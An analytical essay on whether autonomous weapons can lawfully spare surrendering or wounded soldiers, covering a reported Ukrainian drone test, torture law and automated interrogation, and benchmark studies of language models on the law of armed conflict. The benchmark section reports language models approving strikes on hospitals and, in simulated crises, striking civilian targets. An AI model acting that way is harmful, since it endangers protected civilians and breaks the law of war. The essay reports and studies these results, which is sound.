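Some writers argue that nobody can surrender to a machine, because a machine cannot take prisoners. If so, the weapon would not need to recognise surrender, but Sparrow thinks it would also be wrong to let it operate with little human control, because the soldiers it hunted would have no way to save themselves. He also rejects the claim itself, because a weapon must be able to recognise surrender even if it cannot take prisoners.

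### The commander's duty

Schmitt and Thurnher, who defend autonomous weapons, reply that they expect people to keep making the difficult legal judgments, but earlier than they do now. Engineers or officers will make some of them when they program the weapon, and a commander will make the most important one when deciding whether to send it into a particular battle. A court should ask whether that decision was reasonable, given what the weapon could detect, how accurately, and how quickly conditions were changing.

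The commander can reduce the risk by restricting where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians must be able to stay inside a set area, and arguably to stop after a set time. They also accept a version of the interval argument. The more time has passed since a person last adjusted the settings, the more likely the weapon is to produce results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally becomes to use it.

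Schmitt and Thurnher also interpret the duty to take precautions quite strictly. If a weapon has sensors that would help it identify targets, the user must switch them on. If a surveillance drone could first narrow down where the enemy is, the user must send one when that is feasible. An army may not use an autonomous weapon if it expects a human-controlled one to do less harm to civilians, with the same chance of success and no significant extra risk to the operator. They discuss these rules mainly in relation to civilians, but the duty to verify a target also covers anyone else the Protocol forbids soldiers to attack, including people who have surrendered.

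Wood (2026) also argues, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, that the law imposes duties on belligerents, "not their equipment", and notes that a rifle cannot discriminate either. Soldiers must judge whether an enemy is *hors de combat* from the information reasonably available to them, so what the law expects of them depends on how they are fighting. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming and look at him before firing. A fast-jet pilot making a second attack on the same trench has almost no way of knowing who was wounded in the first, and Wood says the law does not require the pilot to know. Wood would judge an autonomous weapon similarly, by how close it is to the fighting and how good its sensors are.

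Wood accepts that "combatants (or combat systems)" must be able to recognise and respond to a clearly expressed surrender, and he believes that software can reliably recognise soldiers laying down their arms and raising their hands. This belief is hard to test without published error rates, and many signals of surrender are less obvious than raised hands. Wood says that attackers must either be able to recognise when wounded people are incapacitated or work under limits that prevent them from striking anyone who is not clearly able to fight.

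One such limit is to let the weapon attack only people who are firing at that moment, an idea Sparrow attributes to the American weapons engineer John Canning. Somebody who is still shooting has plainly not surrendered. Sparrow objects that enemy soldiers would learn to stop shooting whenever the weapon came near. They would be entitled to do so, because holding fire to avoid notice is not perfidy. The weapon would still be useful for stopping enemy fire, but it could not attack troops who were moving or lying in wait, so an army might soon want to remove the limit.

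(Wood also now takes a narrower view of who is *hors de combat* than he did in 2021. He and Umbrello had argued that soldiers who could do nothing to harm the enemy were already out of combat. In a note to the new article, he writes that an enemy is truly defenceless only if he is incapacitated or already detained. This reduces the number of people whom a weapon would have to spare.)

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with between five and ten civilians among the staff. The attacker can destroy the building with a guided bomb, which will kill everyone inside, or send in a small autonomous drone that carries a gun and recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. Wood expects the drone to kill all the soldiers and between three and five civilians, because it will sometimes mistake a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. He argues that if the bomb is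 lawful then so is the drone, and that the attacker is obliged to use the drone because it will kill fewer civilians.

The argument is persuasive about the civilians, at least if the attacker has no better weapon, but the example leaves out surrender. The bomb kills everyone at once, so nobody has time to surrender. The drone has to go from room to room, so soldiers on the third floor will hear the shooting below and may have their hands up when it arrives. Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier inside. If some of them have surrendered before it kills them, the drone creates a problem under Article 41 that the bomb did not, even though it kills fewer people. The comparison with the bomb does not solve this problem, though better recognition of surrender might.

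### Where they disagree

The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on several points. The ICRC, Schmitt and Thurnher, and Wood all hold that the legal duties belong to people and that someone must carry them out before the weapon is beyond human control. None of them thinks autonomy alone makes a weapon unlawful, but all would limit where an autonomous weapon can operate.

The clearest legal disagreement is about what the commander has to judge. The ICRC treats each strike on a person or object as a separate attack, which begins at activation and must be lawful by itself. Wood looks at the whole deployment. In his example, the attacker directs the drone at a command centre, which is a military objective, and the deaths of any civilians it shoots by mistake are incidental, like those a bomb would cause. He adds that a machine does not act or attack but only "executes processes",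 so nothing after launch can be a further decision to attack somebody.

Wood's approach works less well for soldiers who have surrendered than for civilians. If a civilian's death is incidental, the commander must at least weigh it against the military advantage. But the Protocol's proportionality rule, as worded, covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects, so a commander who treated a surrendering soldier's death as incidental could leave it out of the calculation. Because Article 41 was written to protect that soldier, it makes more sense to ask whether the commander should have foreseen that the weapon would strike surrendering soldiers.

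They also disagree about how much risk the law permits. The ICRC treats a significant risk of striking protected people as a reason not to use the weapon against people at all. Wood thinks a commander may accept even a very limited weapon when failure could lose a campaign. Schmitt and Thurnher ask what a reasonable attacker would do, and insist that the law must not demand more of machines than of weapons operated by people.

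Better evidence could settle some of the remaining disagreement. Wood believes that machines can reliably recognise the usual gestures of surrender, while the ICRC believes that they cannot reliably interpret them in context. A proper trial would show who is closer to the truth about a particular weapon. Armies could also measure how often soldiers surrender or are wounded while a weapon is searching for them, and how long they then wait for someone to collect them. The ICRC would find it harder to call the risk significant if such cases arose in one strike in 100,000 in some kind of battle, and Schmitt and Thurnher would struggle to call the commander's decision reasonable if they arose in one in ten.

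### The test near Bakhmut

These arguments were mostly about hypothetical weapons until 10 June 2026, when New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a test in Ukraine two years earlier. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), official policy forbids using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target.

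Kokhanovskyy said this was a single test with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, on a heavily contested part of the front. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the drones were programmed to fly several kilometres to a designated area before switching to what he called "Terminator mode". They then searched for targets and attacked them with no video link to an operator. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

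If that description is accurate, the test fails the ICRC's requirement. The users could not have judged every possible strike, because the drones would attack whatever they found, including a wounded man or a civilian who had stayed behind. The drones must have had some kind of target profile, since they presumably ignored objects such as trees. A narrow profile would make the test easier to defend, but "everything it sees" does not suggest one.

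The attack is easier to defend under Schmitt and Thurnher's approach. The users limited the drones to one area, and if they had good reason to believe that all the civilians had left, the attack need not have been indiscriminate. The time between launch and attack was probably also short, because a small quadcopter can rarely stay in the air for more than an hour. At the invented rate of 2 percent an hour, a soldier who was a lawful target at launch would have had about a 1 percent chance of becoming protected in half an hour.

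That figure applies only if somebody had checked the soldier at launch. Kokhanovskyy's account, as reported, mentions piloted drones surveying the area afterwards but doesn't mention a survey beforehand. If nobody had looked, some of the soldiers there might already have been wounded or trying to surrender when the drones took off. If such soldiers waited an average of two hours to be collected, their share would be about 4 percent based on the earlier figures, even if the drones struck within 20 seconds. The drones were on a tight leash in terms of time, but not in Sparrow's full sense, which also requires a person to be watching the possible targets.

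Sending ten drones adds to the problem because, if the first one wounded a soldier without killing him, the second could have found him on the ground and struck him again. There was no video feed to show whether this happened, and a later flight over the bodies would be unlikely to reveal it.

Launching ten drones and killing a couple of soldiers is probably too little to amount to denial of quarter. But Kokhanovskyy also said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He may only have been advertising the drones' effectiveness. A commander who launched many more drones, expecting them to kill everyone, would find it hard to deny conducting hostilities on the basis that there would be no survivors.

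Wood would presumably ask whether these drones were reliable enough for this mission. If they could recognise surrender and spare people who were clearly surrendering, his answer might be yes, but "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that they did neither. His comparison with the jet pilot doesn't help the users much either, because a jet pilot flies too fast to see the wounded, whereas a quadcopter has a camera and can hover. Piloted drones reached the same area afterwards, so the users may well have been able to send them in the first place, although jamming might have prevented that at the time of the attack. If it did not, the users gave up a chance to see whether anyone was surrendering, and they would need a good military reason for that.

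## What does the ban on torture have to do with autonomous targeting?

The ban on torture rarely determines whether a weapon may strike someone, because it mainly protects people who are already under someone else's control. The soldiers whom the ten drones reportedly hit near Bakhmut were not prisoners, so the attack was not torture, even if it was wrong for other reasons.

Armies that use autonomous weapons still have to think about the ban on torture, because a robot may have to guard people who surrender to it, and armies may use software to question them. Interrogators may also obtain names by torture and pass them to the people who draw up target lists.

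### Unnecessary suffering

When people call a weapon "torture" because its wounds are so painful, the relevant rule is the ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, not the ban on torture. Goodman bases his case against needless killing on the same rule. It goes back to an 1868 declaration in which a group of states gave up small explosive bullets. Later treaties ban bullets that expand in the body, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind.

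The rule against unnecessary suffering weighs the suffering a weapon causes against its military use. Shell fragments can leave a soldier in agony for hours, and the law permits this because armies need some way of putting enemy soldiers out of action. It prohibits only harm beyond what that purpose requires. The ban on torture allows no such weighing, so an interrogator cannot justify torture by the value of the information.

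Autonomy makes little difference under the rule against unnecessary suffering, because that rule mostly concerns what a weapon does to the body. A quadcopter carrying a grenade causes the same wounds whether a person or a program picks the target. Software would matter more if it controlled the injury itself, for instance by controlling how long a heat beam stays on someone.

### What makes treatment torture

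Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* contains the best-known definition of torture. Like the ICRC's definition, it requires severe pain, inflicted intentionally and for a purpose, but it also requires that a public official inflict the pain, instigate it, or at least acquiesce in it. The purposes it lists include obtaining information, punishment, intimidation, coercion and discrimination. It excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions.

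Software could record the temperature of a cell, the hours a prisoner has gone without sleep, or his heart rate, but to judge the element of severity it would have to infer from these how much he was suffering. Judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, said that no precise threshold of suffering exists. They look first at how serious the harm is objectively, and then at its effect on the victim, which may depend on age, sex or health. A night in a cold cell that a healthy recruit would find merely unpleasant might be dangerous for an old man with a weak heart.

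In its appeal judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic* (2002), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that some acts, including sexual violence, establish suffering by themselves, so nobody needs to measure the victim's pain. For these acts, software would only have to recognise what somebody did.

The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* allows judges to infer intent from the facts and circumstances, and it does not require that the perpetrator personally thought the pain "severe". An interrogator who breaks a prisoner's fingers one after another cannot escape conviction by saying that he considered the pain mild. A program with a video of the whole session might well draw the same inference about his intent as a judge.

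Purpose is harder to see on video. A medic who sets a broken leg without anaesthetic may cause as much pain as an interrogator who twists it, and their movements may look similar. A microphone would help more than a camera here, because an interrogator usually asks questions. If a guard punishes a prisoner in silence, the software has much less evidence of purpose. However, the *Kunarac* appeal judges held that once a prohibited purpose is present, it does not matter that the perpetrator also had another, even a sexual one.

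Software could use records to check for some forms of official involvement, such as whether the interrogator is on a government payroll. But acquiescence depends on what an official knew and failed to stop.

Under the law of armed conflict, an act can be torture even if no official is involved. The tribunal took this view in its 2001 trial judgment in *The Prosecutor v. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic*, a case against three Bosnian Serbs for crimes against Muslim women and girls in and around the town of Foča. It departed from two of its 1998 judgments, which had treated the Convention's definition as general customary law. The judges reasoned that human rights law mainly restrains states, while the law of armed conflict binds every party to a war and punishes individuals, so a member of a rebel militia can commit torture. The appeal judges agreed, and the ICRC takes the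 same view in *What is the definition of torture and ill treatment?* (2005).

The International Criminal Court has separate definitions of torture as a war crime, which requires an armed conflict, and as a crime against humanity, which requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The table leaves out these two requirements.

| | UN Convention | *Kunarac* | ICC war crime (international conflict) | ICC crime against humanity |
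|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain or suffering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prohibited purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official involvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Victim's situation | Not specified | Taking no active part in hostilities | Protected by a Geneva Convention | In custody or under the perpetrator's control |

An ordinary attack on enemy soldiers is not torture, however painful, because soldiers who are still fighting are taking an active part in hostilities and are in nobody's custody (last row).

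Many of these differences would not matter for a program that monitors a prison. The ICRC's *Torture and other forms of ill-treatment* explains that the law also forbids cruel or inhuman treatment, which requires no particular purpose. The program could raise an alarm whenever a guard seemed to be causing serious pain, and leave a court to decide whether it was torture. A program that decides what guards are allowed to do would need a much more exact definition. Governments have disagreed about that definition, and even individual governments have been inconsistent.

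### Two American definitions of "severe"

When the United States joined the Convention in 1994, it attached its own understanding of torture. Under it, the perpetrator must "specifically" intend severe pain or suffering, and mental suffering counts only if it involves prolonged harm from certain causes, such as a threat of imminent death. Congress put a similar definition into criminal law but did not define "severe".

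In August 2002, while the U.S. government was holding suspected members of al-Qaeda, the Department of Justice's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002) concluded that, to count as torture, physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The department's lawyers took this standard partly from statutes on health benefits, which mention severe pain as a possible symptom of a medical emergency. Those statutes tell insurers and hospitals when a patient needs urgent treatment, so they are an odd source for the limits of interrogation.

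The memorandum leaked to the press in June 2004, and the department withdrew it that month. The replacement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), rejected the comparison with organ failure. It also recognised severe physical suffering as distinct from severe physical pain. The earlier memorandum had treated the two as a single concept.

Suppose guards keep a prisoner standing in a cold cell for two days. His legs and back hurt badly, but he has no injury and the pain is well below that of organ failure. Under the 2002 definition this is not torture, and his exhaustion and shivering don't count toward it. Under the 2004 definition it could be torture, because his pain may count as severe without being that extreme, and because two days of cold and exhaustion may amount to severe suffering by themselves.

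To switch to the second definition, an engineer who had automated the first would have had to lower a threshold and add a way to estimate suffering separately from pain. Data on prisoners could not have settled which definition to use, because the two memoranda defined the word differently. When a concept is contested in this way, somebody has to choose whose definition to encode.

Even the choice of definition does not determine what the software would decide. On the same day in 2002, the department's lawyers signed a second memorandum, which approved the CIA's harsh interrogation techniques "method by method", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New ’02 torture memo disclosed*. When the department adopted a broader definition in 2004, its lawyers wrote in a footnote that they had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on detainees and did not believe that any of the conclusions would be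 different. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, in 2005, the department applied the new standard to a set of CIA techniques and again found them lawful. If a government trained software on its own lawyers' decisions, the software would learn how those lawyers applied the definition as well as what it said.

Software makes it easy to check interrogation techniques one at a time, but such a check could approve every technique and still miss torture. Droege writes that an assessment of ill-treatment must consider all the circumstances of the case. In January 2009 Susan Crawford, the official who decided which Guantánamo detainees would stand trial, told the *Washington Post* that American interrogators had tortured Mohammed al-Qahtani. She said they had used only authorised techniques, but the combination and persistence of those techniques made the treatment torture.

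### Prisoners of a machine

Once people have surrendered to a robot, they are in the power of the army that operates it, and that army must treat them humanely. The Third Geneva Convention requires the army to move prisoners out of the combat zone as soon as possible and to give them food, water and medical care on the way, none of which a robot with a machine gun can do by itself.

Suppose three men surrender to such a robot in January, and it keeps them lying in the snow for six hours. If its radio link has failed and nobody knows they are there, this is not torture, because no person intends their suffering or wants anything from it. The army may still have broken its duty to care for prisoners, particularly if it sent the robot out with no plan for collecting them. If an officer is watching the video feed and leaves them there until they reveal where their minefields are, the robot's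 behavior is the same, but the officer has supplied the intention and purpose that were missing in the first case.

A robot guard would also have to decide when to shoot, which makes the treatment of prisoners a targeting problem again. A prisoner who gets up and stamps his feet to keep warm may look as if he is about to run. Prisoners who try to escape can lose their protection, but the Third Geneva Convention treats shooting at them as an extreme measure and requires a warning first.

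The presence of the machine may be a threat in itself. In *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, McAllister (2017) suggests that a prisoner facing a robot may believe that only a human could show mercy, and that interrogators could exploit this. She regards the law on threats of torture as unsettled. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had subjected a kidnapper to inhuman treatment, but not torture, when they threatened him with intolerable pain unless he told them where a missing boy was. A court might reach a similar verdict on an officer who put an armed robot in the interrogation room to intimidate a prisoner without stating a threat.

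### Automated interrogation

The CIA tested a computer as an interrogator in 1983. According to McAllister, the program probed its subject for weak points and recorded the topics it had covered, which let it surprise him more as the sessions went on. The subject could switch it off, but the CIA noted in its report that he would not have this option in a real interrogation overseas. Researchers at the University of Arizona later built a border kiosk that questions travellers and checks their eyes, voice and posture for signs of lying. One of them said that people detect lies about 54 percent of the time and that the kiosk had reached 90 percent in the laboratory. Travellers with something to hide may behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory.

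Today's language models converse much more fluently than either system. Asking questions is lawful, whether a person or a machine asks them, but software doesn't get tired, so unless somebody sets a limit, it can question a man for thirty hours without letting him sleep.

McAllister argues that such machines could open a gap in the Convention. Torture requires intention, and many people doubt that a robot can intend anything. If a robot hurts a prisoner, any guilty intent would have to be a person's, and each person involved can deny having it. She also worries that if people come to believe robots do have intentions, officials may avoid responsibility by blaming a "rogue" machine.

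McAllister bases part of her case on the 2002 memorandum, which said that an act counted as torture only if inflicting pain was the interrogator's "precise objective". Someone who knew that severe pain would follow, but wanted only the information, would lack the required intent. The memorandum conceded that a jury would probably infer the intent anyway. McAllister argues that lawyers who could defend a human interrogator this way would find it even easier if a robot came between the interrogator and the prisoner.

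The obvious reply is that the intent of the people using the machine is enough to make its act torture. The Convention covers "any act" that inflicts the pain, and it reaches officials who instigate torture or acquiesce in it. An officer who connects a prisoner to an electric generator on a timer and leaves the room is a torturer, although the timer has no intent. So is an officer who tells a robot to get an answer by any means, knowing what it will do. McAllister herself cites a ruling of the Yugoslavia tribunal that a person who gives an order, aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will result, accepts that crime.

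This reply covers most cases, but not a system designed for lawful interviews that hurts a prisoner in a way nobody expected. McAllister accepts that responsibility is clearer for a robot built to torture than for a system like this. The first time it happens, nobody may have committed torture. If officials learn what happened and keep using the system unchanged, they will find it much harder to deny that they acquiesced.

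McAllister wants an additional protocol to the Convention that would define torture by conduct instead of intent and hold people liable for foreseeable abuse by robots. The foreseeability rule would help with the interview system. Removing intent is riskier, because the medic who sets a leg without anaesthetic also knowingly causes severe pain, so the protocol would need another way to exclude medical treatment. She answers the objection that the existing text is sufficient by pointing out that it did not stop American lawyers from approving brutal treatment by human interrogators. But lawyers that determined could probably find a way around a protocol too.

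### Names obtained by torture

Article 15 of the Convention forbids states to use a statement obtained by torture as evidence "in any proceedings", except against the alleged torturer. That clearly covers trials, but probably not a meeting where officers choose targets. Britain's highest court made a similar distinction in 2005. It excluded such statements from court, but several judges accepted that the authorities could act on them in an emergency, for example to find a bomb. So it is debatable whether the Convention stops an army from adding a name to a target list because a prisoner gave it under torture.

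The attacker's duty to verify the target is a firmer objection, because people in great pain often say whatever they think will make it stop. After interrogators had mistreated al-Qahtani, the Pentagon reported that he had identified 30 other prisoners as bodyguards of Osama bin Laden. He later withdrew his statements. An army with independent evidence against a person could lawfully attack him even if his name first came up under torture, but an army that has only the tortured man's word has done little to verify the target.

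Software can make false information from torture more harmful by hiding its source and spreading the error. Suppose a tortured prisoner names ten men as fighters, and six of them are not. An analyst enters all ten in a database as known fighters, without recording how the interrogators got the names. A program then flags each man's 20 closest contacts. If none of the contacts overlap, the six false names have put 120 more people under suspicion, with no record of torture in their files. The army could limit the damage by keeping the source attached to every record and preventing the program from drawing further conclusions from coerced statements. This works only if the interrogators admit what they did, which is unlikely, especially if their government has told them it was not torture.

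### Living under drones

Some critics argue that constant surveillance by armed drones is itself a form of ill-treatment. In 2012, researchers from the law schools of Stanford and New York University published interviews with people from North Waziristan, Pakistan, where American drones circled day and night. People described constant fear, and some had stopped going to funerals or gathering in groups. Such mental suffering could well be severe.

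The other elements of torture are harder to establish. An army that watches a valley to find fighters does not necessarily want the residents to suffer, although intimidation is one of the purposes the Convention lists. It is also debatable whether anyone controls the people below a drone. Nils Melzer, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, argued in 2017 that force outside custody can be torture if someone deliberately uses it to inflict pain on a powerless person for a purpose. A farmer whom a drone chases across an open field has a strong claim to be powerless. But the International Criminal Court requires custody or control for torture as a crime against humanity, and its judges might not find that a pilot ten kilometres away had control over the farmer.

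Most criticism of these practices relies on other rules. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says autonomous weapons threaten "at least" six human rights obligations and principles. The six it discusses include life, dignity and privacy, but not freedom from torture. In May 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. Pilots had watched people through cameras and pursued them. The commission also found that posting videos of the victims was an outrage upon personal dignity, a war crime closely related to inhuman treatment.

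Additional Protocol I also forbids acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. This rule fits the pursuit of civilians better than the ban on torture does, because it applies even when nobody is holding them captive. The rule could also apply to drones that nobody is steering. If an army programs armed drones to fly low over a village every night so that the residents will leave, the people who ordered the flights have the purpose that the drones' software lacks.

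## Does the law require a human to judge, or only a correct result?

Suppose an army used an autonomous drone that identified combatants, and spared people who were surrendering or wounded, more reliably than its soldiers do. Some critics of autonomous weapons object that machines get these decisions wrong, and they would have no objection left. Others would say the army was still breaking the law, because they think the law requires a person to decide, however accurate machines become. And some think it would be wrong to let the drone kill anyone even if the law allowed it.

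Campaigners often treat these claims as one, but they need different kinds of support. Tests can measure a machine's accuracy, but whether accuracy is enough depends on what the treaties mean and on what people owe to those they kill. The treaties require people to exercise judgment, though probably not about each target at the last moment.

### Why no formula covers every case

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why nobody can write a rule that settles every case in advance. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". It arises because the people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined. General words therefore have both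 clear and doubtful cases, and whoever applies the rule to a doubtful case has to choose whether the rule covers it.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because anyone with the right instrument can check whether a driver broke it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because the driver, and later a court, must decide what is reasonable. In the law of armed conflict, the 1868 declaration on explosive bullets sets a rule by banning explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Proportionality is a standard, because it forbids "excessive" civilian harm without setting an amount.

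Even the 400-gram rule uses a term that can be unclear in new cases. The states that signed the declaration had bullets in mind. If an army built a 300-gram drone that flew at a man's head and exploded, weighing it would not settle whether it was a "projectile".

Critics once concluded that software could not apply such concepts. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2012 that the law had no definition of a civilian that programmers could translate into machine code, as Trabucco and Heller recount in *Beyond the Ban* (2022). This was a serious objection then, because most proposals for lawful robots relied on explicit instructions.

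The reply to Sharkey is that a system trained on cases needs no explicit definition. Children learn to use the word "vehicle" correctly by hearing people apply it to cars and lorries, without being given a definition. Likewise, a model trained on millions of labelled pictures can distinguish a soldier from a farmer in most of them, although no programmer has defined either. Sharkey was right that the definition is missing, but it no longer follows that a machine cannot tell them apart.

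Training does not remove the open texture, however. In clear cases nearly everyone would apply the same label, and the system can learn it. In doubtful cases the system will reproduce the judgments of whoever labelled the data, just as a program trained on the Guantánamo tribunals would have learned the government's definition of an enemy combatant. A good model might predict quite accurately what most military lawyers would say about the 300-gram drone, but the legal question would remain open until states or a court settled it.

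### How well language models answer legal questions

Researchers have begun to test language models on this body of law, so claims from before 2025 about what machines cannot understand are now mostly of historical interest. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, Marine Corps teaching material on rules of engagement, and a military ethics regulation. The two best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4 percent. The worst, the small model Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1 percent. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33 percent.

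These scores are high, but they may prove little, as one of the published questions shows. A unit has found a target whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage and kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the unit may attack only if the harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can get this right by repeating the standard, without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. Even the stronger models scored lower on the treatment of detainees.

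*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set nine models a harder task. Each model wrote a plan of action for each of 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The scenarios included legal traps such as human shields and military targets next to protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the law at 92 percent of the points where a violation was possible, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so at 88.5 percent. Their violations tended to be subtle, such as misjudging proportionality when several objectives competed.

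A drone whose communications are jammed would have to rely on a small model. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored only 31 to 38.5 percent, and some of their plans approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When Li and colleagues compressed the weakest of the three to save memory, its score fell to 7.5 percent.

In another small experiment that bears on rules and standards, Li and colleagues had models judge whether other models' plans were lawful, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. With a checklist written by military lawyers, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 percent of the time on average. When the models had to use their own legal judgment, agreement fell to 71.1 percent, and the share of lawful plans they wrongly judged unlawful rose from about 6 percent to 20 percent.

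This is what we would expect from Hart's distinction, since the lawyers had already turned the standard into something closer to a rule. But there were only 27 cases, so the gap is about five verdicts per model. The checklist may also have included some of the experts' own views, which would make it easier for the models to agree with them. In the main test, the three models that graded the plans were also among the nine that wrote them.

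A model may also reproduce a rule correctly and then break it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing from a menu that included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. At least one country struck a purely civilian target in 5 of the 30 runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third of the runs with GPT-4o, and 20 of the 30 with LLaMA 3.1. Any such strike breaks the law, though these strikes were a small share of all moves. Even LLaMA averaged only 3.5 per run, and each run allowed up to 252 moves.

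Refusing to help is a poor substitute for legal judgment. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, found that most of the eight models they tested rejected requests that openly violated the law. Those requests are the easy case because the violation is explicit. Li and colleagues found that how often a model refused military questions poorly predicted how lawful its plans were when it did answer. Most violations happened because a model failed to notice that a legal limit applied.

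Results are weaker still in human rights law, a neighbouring field. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic scenarios that human rights lawyers had annotated. The models had to work through the legal reasoning and propose remedies, and their overall accuracy ranged from 34 to 58 percent.

Stronger models have come out since most of these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can now do. The more important limitation is that the researchers supplied the facts in words. Most of the difficult work is recognizing that a man is a wounded soldier who has dropped his rifle, and an autonomous weapon has to do that from sensor data. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of vision models on the law of armed conflict.

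When Li and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the information in a scenario with conflicting reports, Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. The score measures tactics, not legality, but ignoring contradictions would be dangerous in a weapon, because the presumption of civilian status applies only if the attacker recognizes that there is doubt.

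### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

Even a machine that passed all these tests might not satisfy the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A drone cannot be one of them, because only people and the states or groups they act for can owe legal duties. The ICRC concludes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this "to machine processes". Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states took a similar position in 2021.

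On this reading, a correct result is not enough. If a court convicted people on the output of a perfect lie detector, every verdict would be right, but the accused would still have been denied a trial. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes the related argument that any system of justice for human beings has to rely on human reason. The comparison with a court is limited, though, because a trial gives the accused a chance to answer, and an enemy soldier doesn't get that chance even from a human sniper.

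The main reply is that a person who lawfully activates a weapon has already made the targeting decision. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics who object to a machine "deciding" to kill are accidentally treating it as a person. In his view, the machine carries out instructions people gave it, and the decision belongs to whoever chose what kinds of people and objects it would strike.

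Heller adds that armies have long attacked without choosing individual targets. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. Soldiers firing a barrage aim at an area rather than at particular people. If the law required a human decision about each target, these methods would be unlawful too, and hardly anyone thinks they are.

This reading of the words is persuasive. An officer who sends a weapon to attack enemy submarines in a particular stretch of sea has planned and decided upon an attack. The ICRC does not really dispute this, since it accepts some autonomous weapons if users can assess every possible strike in advance. Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if the target turns out to be protected, but it does not specify who must notice. States have never taken that duty to outlaw missiles that nobody can recall, so it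 probably doesn't oblige a person to watch every weapon until it hits.

But the reply only works if the officer had good reason to think the weapon would strike lawful targets. This is easier with submarines than with infantry, whose legal status can change before the weapon strikes. An officer who decides in advance to attack infantry must rely on the machine to spare those who are out of the fight, so the legal question again depends on how accurate the machine is.

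Is relying on the machine in this way the delegation that the ICRC rules out? Commanders already rely on what other people see. A captain who tells a corporal to hold fire on anyone surrendering will not see most of the people the corporal spares. But the corporal is also bound by the law and must disobey a plainly unlawful order. If the captain sends a machine, only the captain and the others who planned the attack have those duties. This is a good reason to demand more of their planning, but it does not prove that planning could never be enough.

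Some lawyers who want a human to decide on each attack concede that the targeting rules do not clearly require this. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find it hard to identify any existing rule that expressly requires "meaningful human control", which they define as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack. They look instead to the Martens clause, a provision in treaties since 1899 that appeals to "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Trabucco and Heller, who oppose a ban, cite some evidence about the public conscience from polling in 26 countries, in which more than 60 percent of people rejected autonomous weapons.

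Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can create new duties or only help interpret existing ones. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge the risk of relying on it, and note that many states and commentators rejected the ICRC's attempt in 2009 to derive a duty to capture from equally general principles. They find stronger support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN's Human Rights Committee warned that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, but it did not prohibit them.

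### The freedom not to shoot

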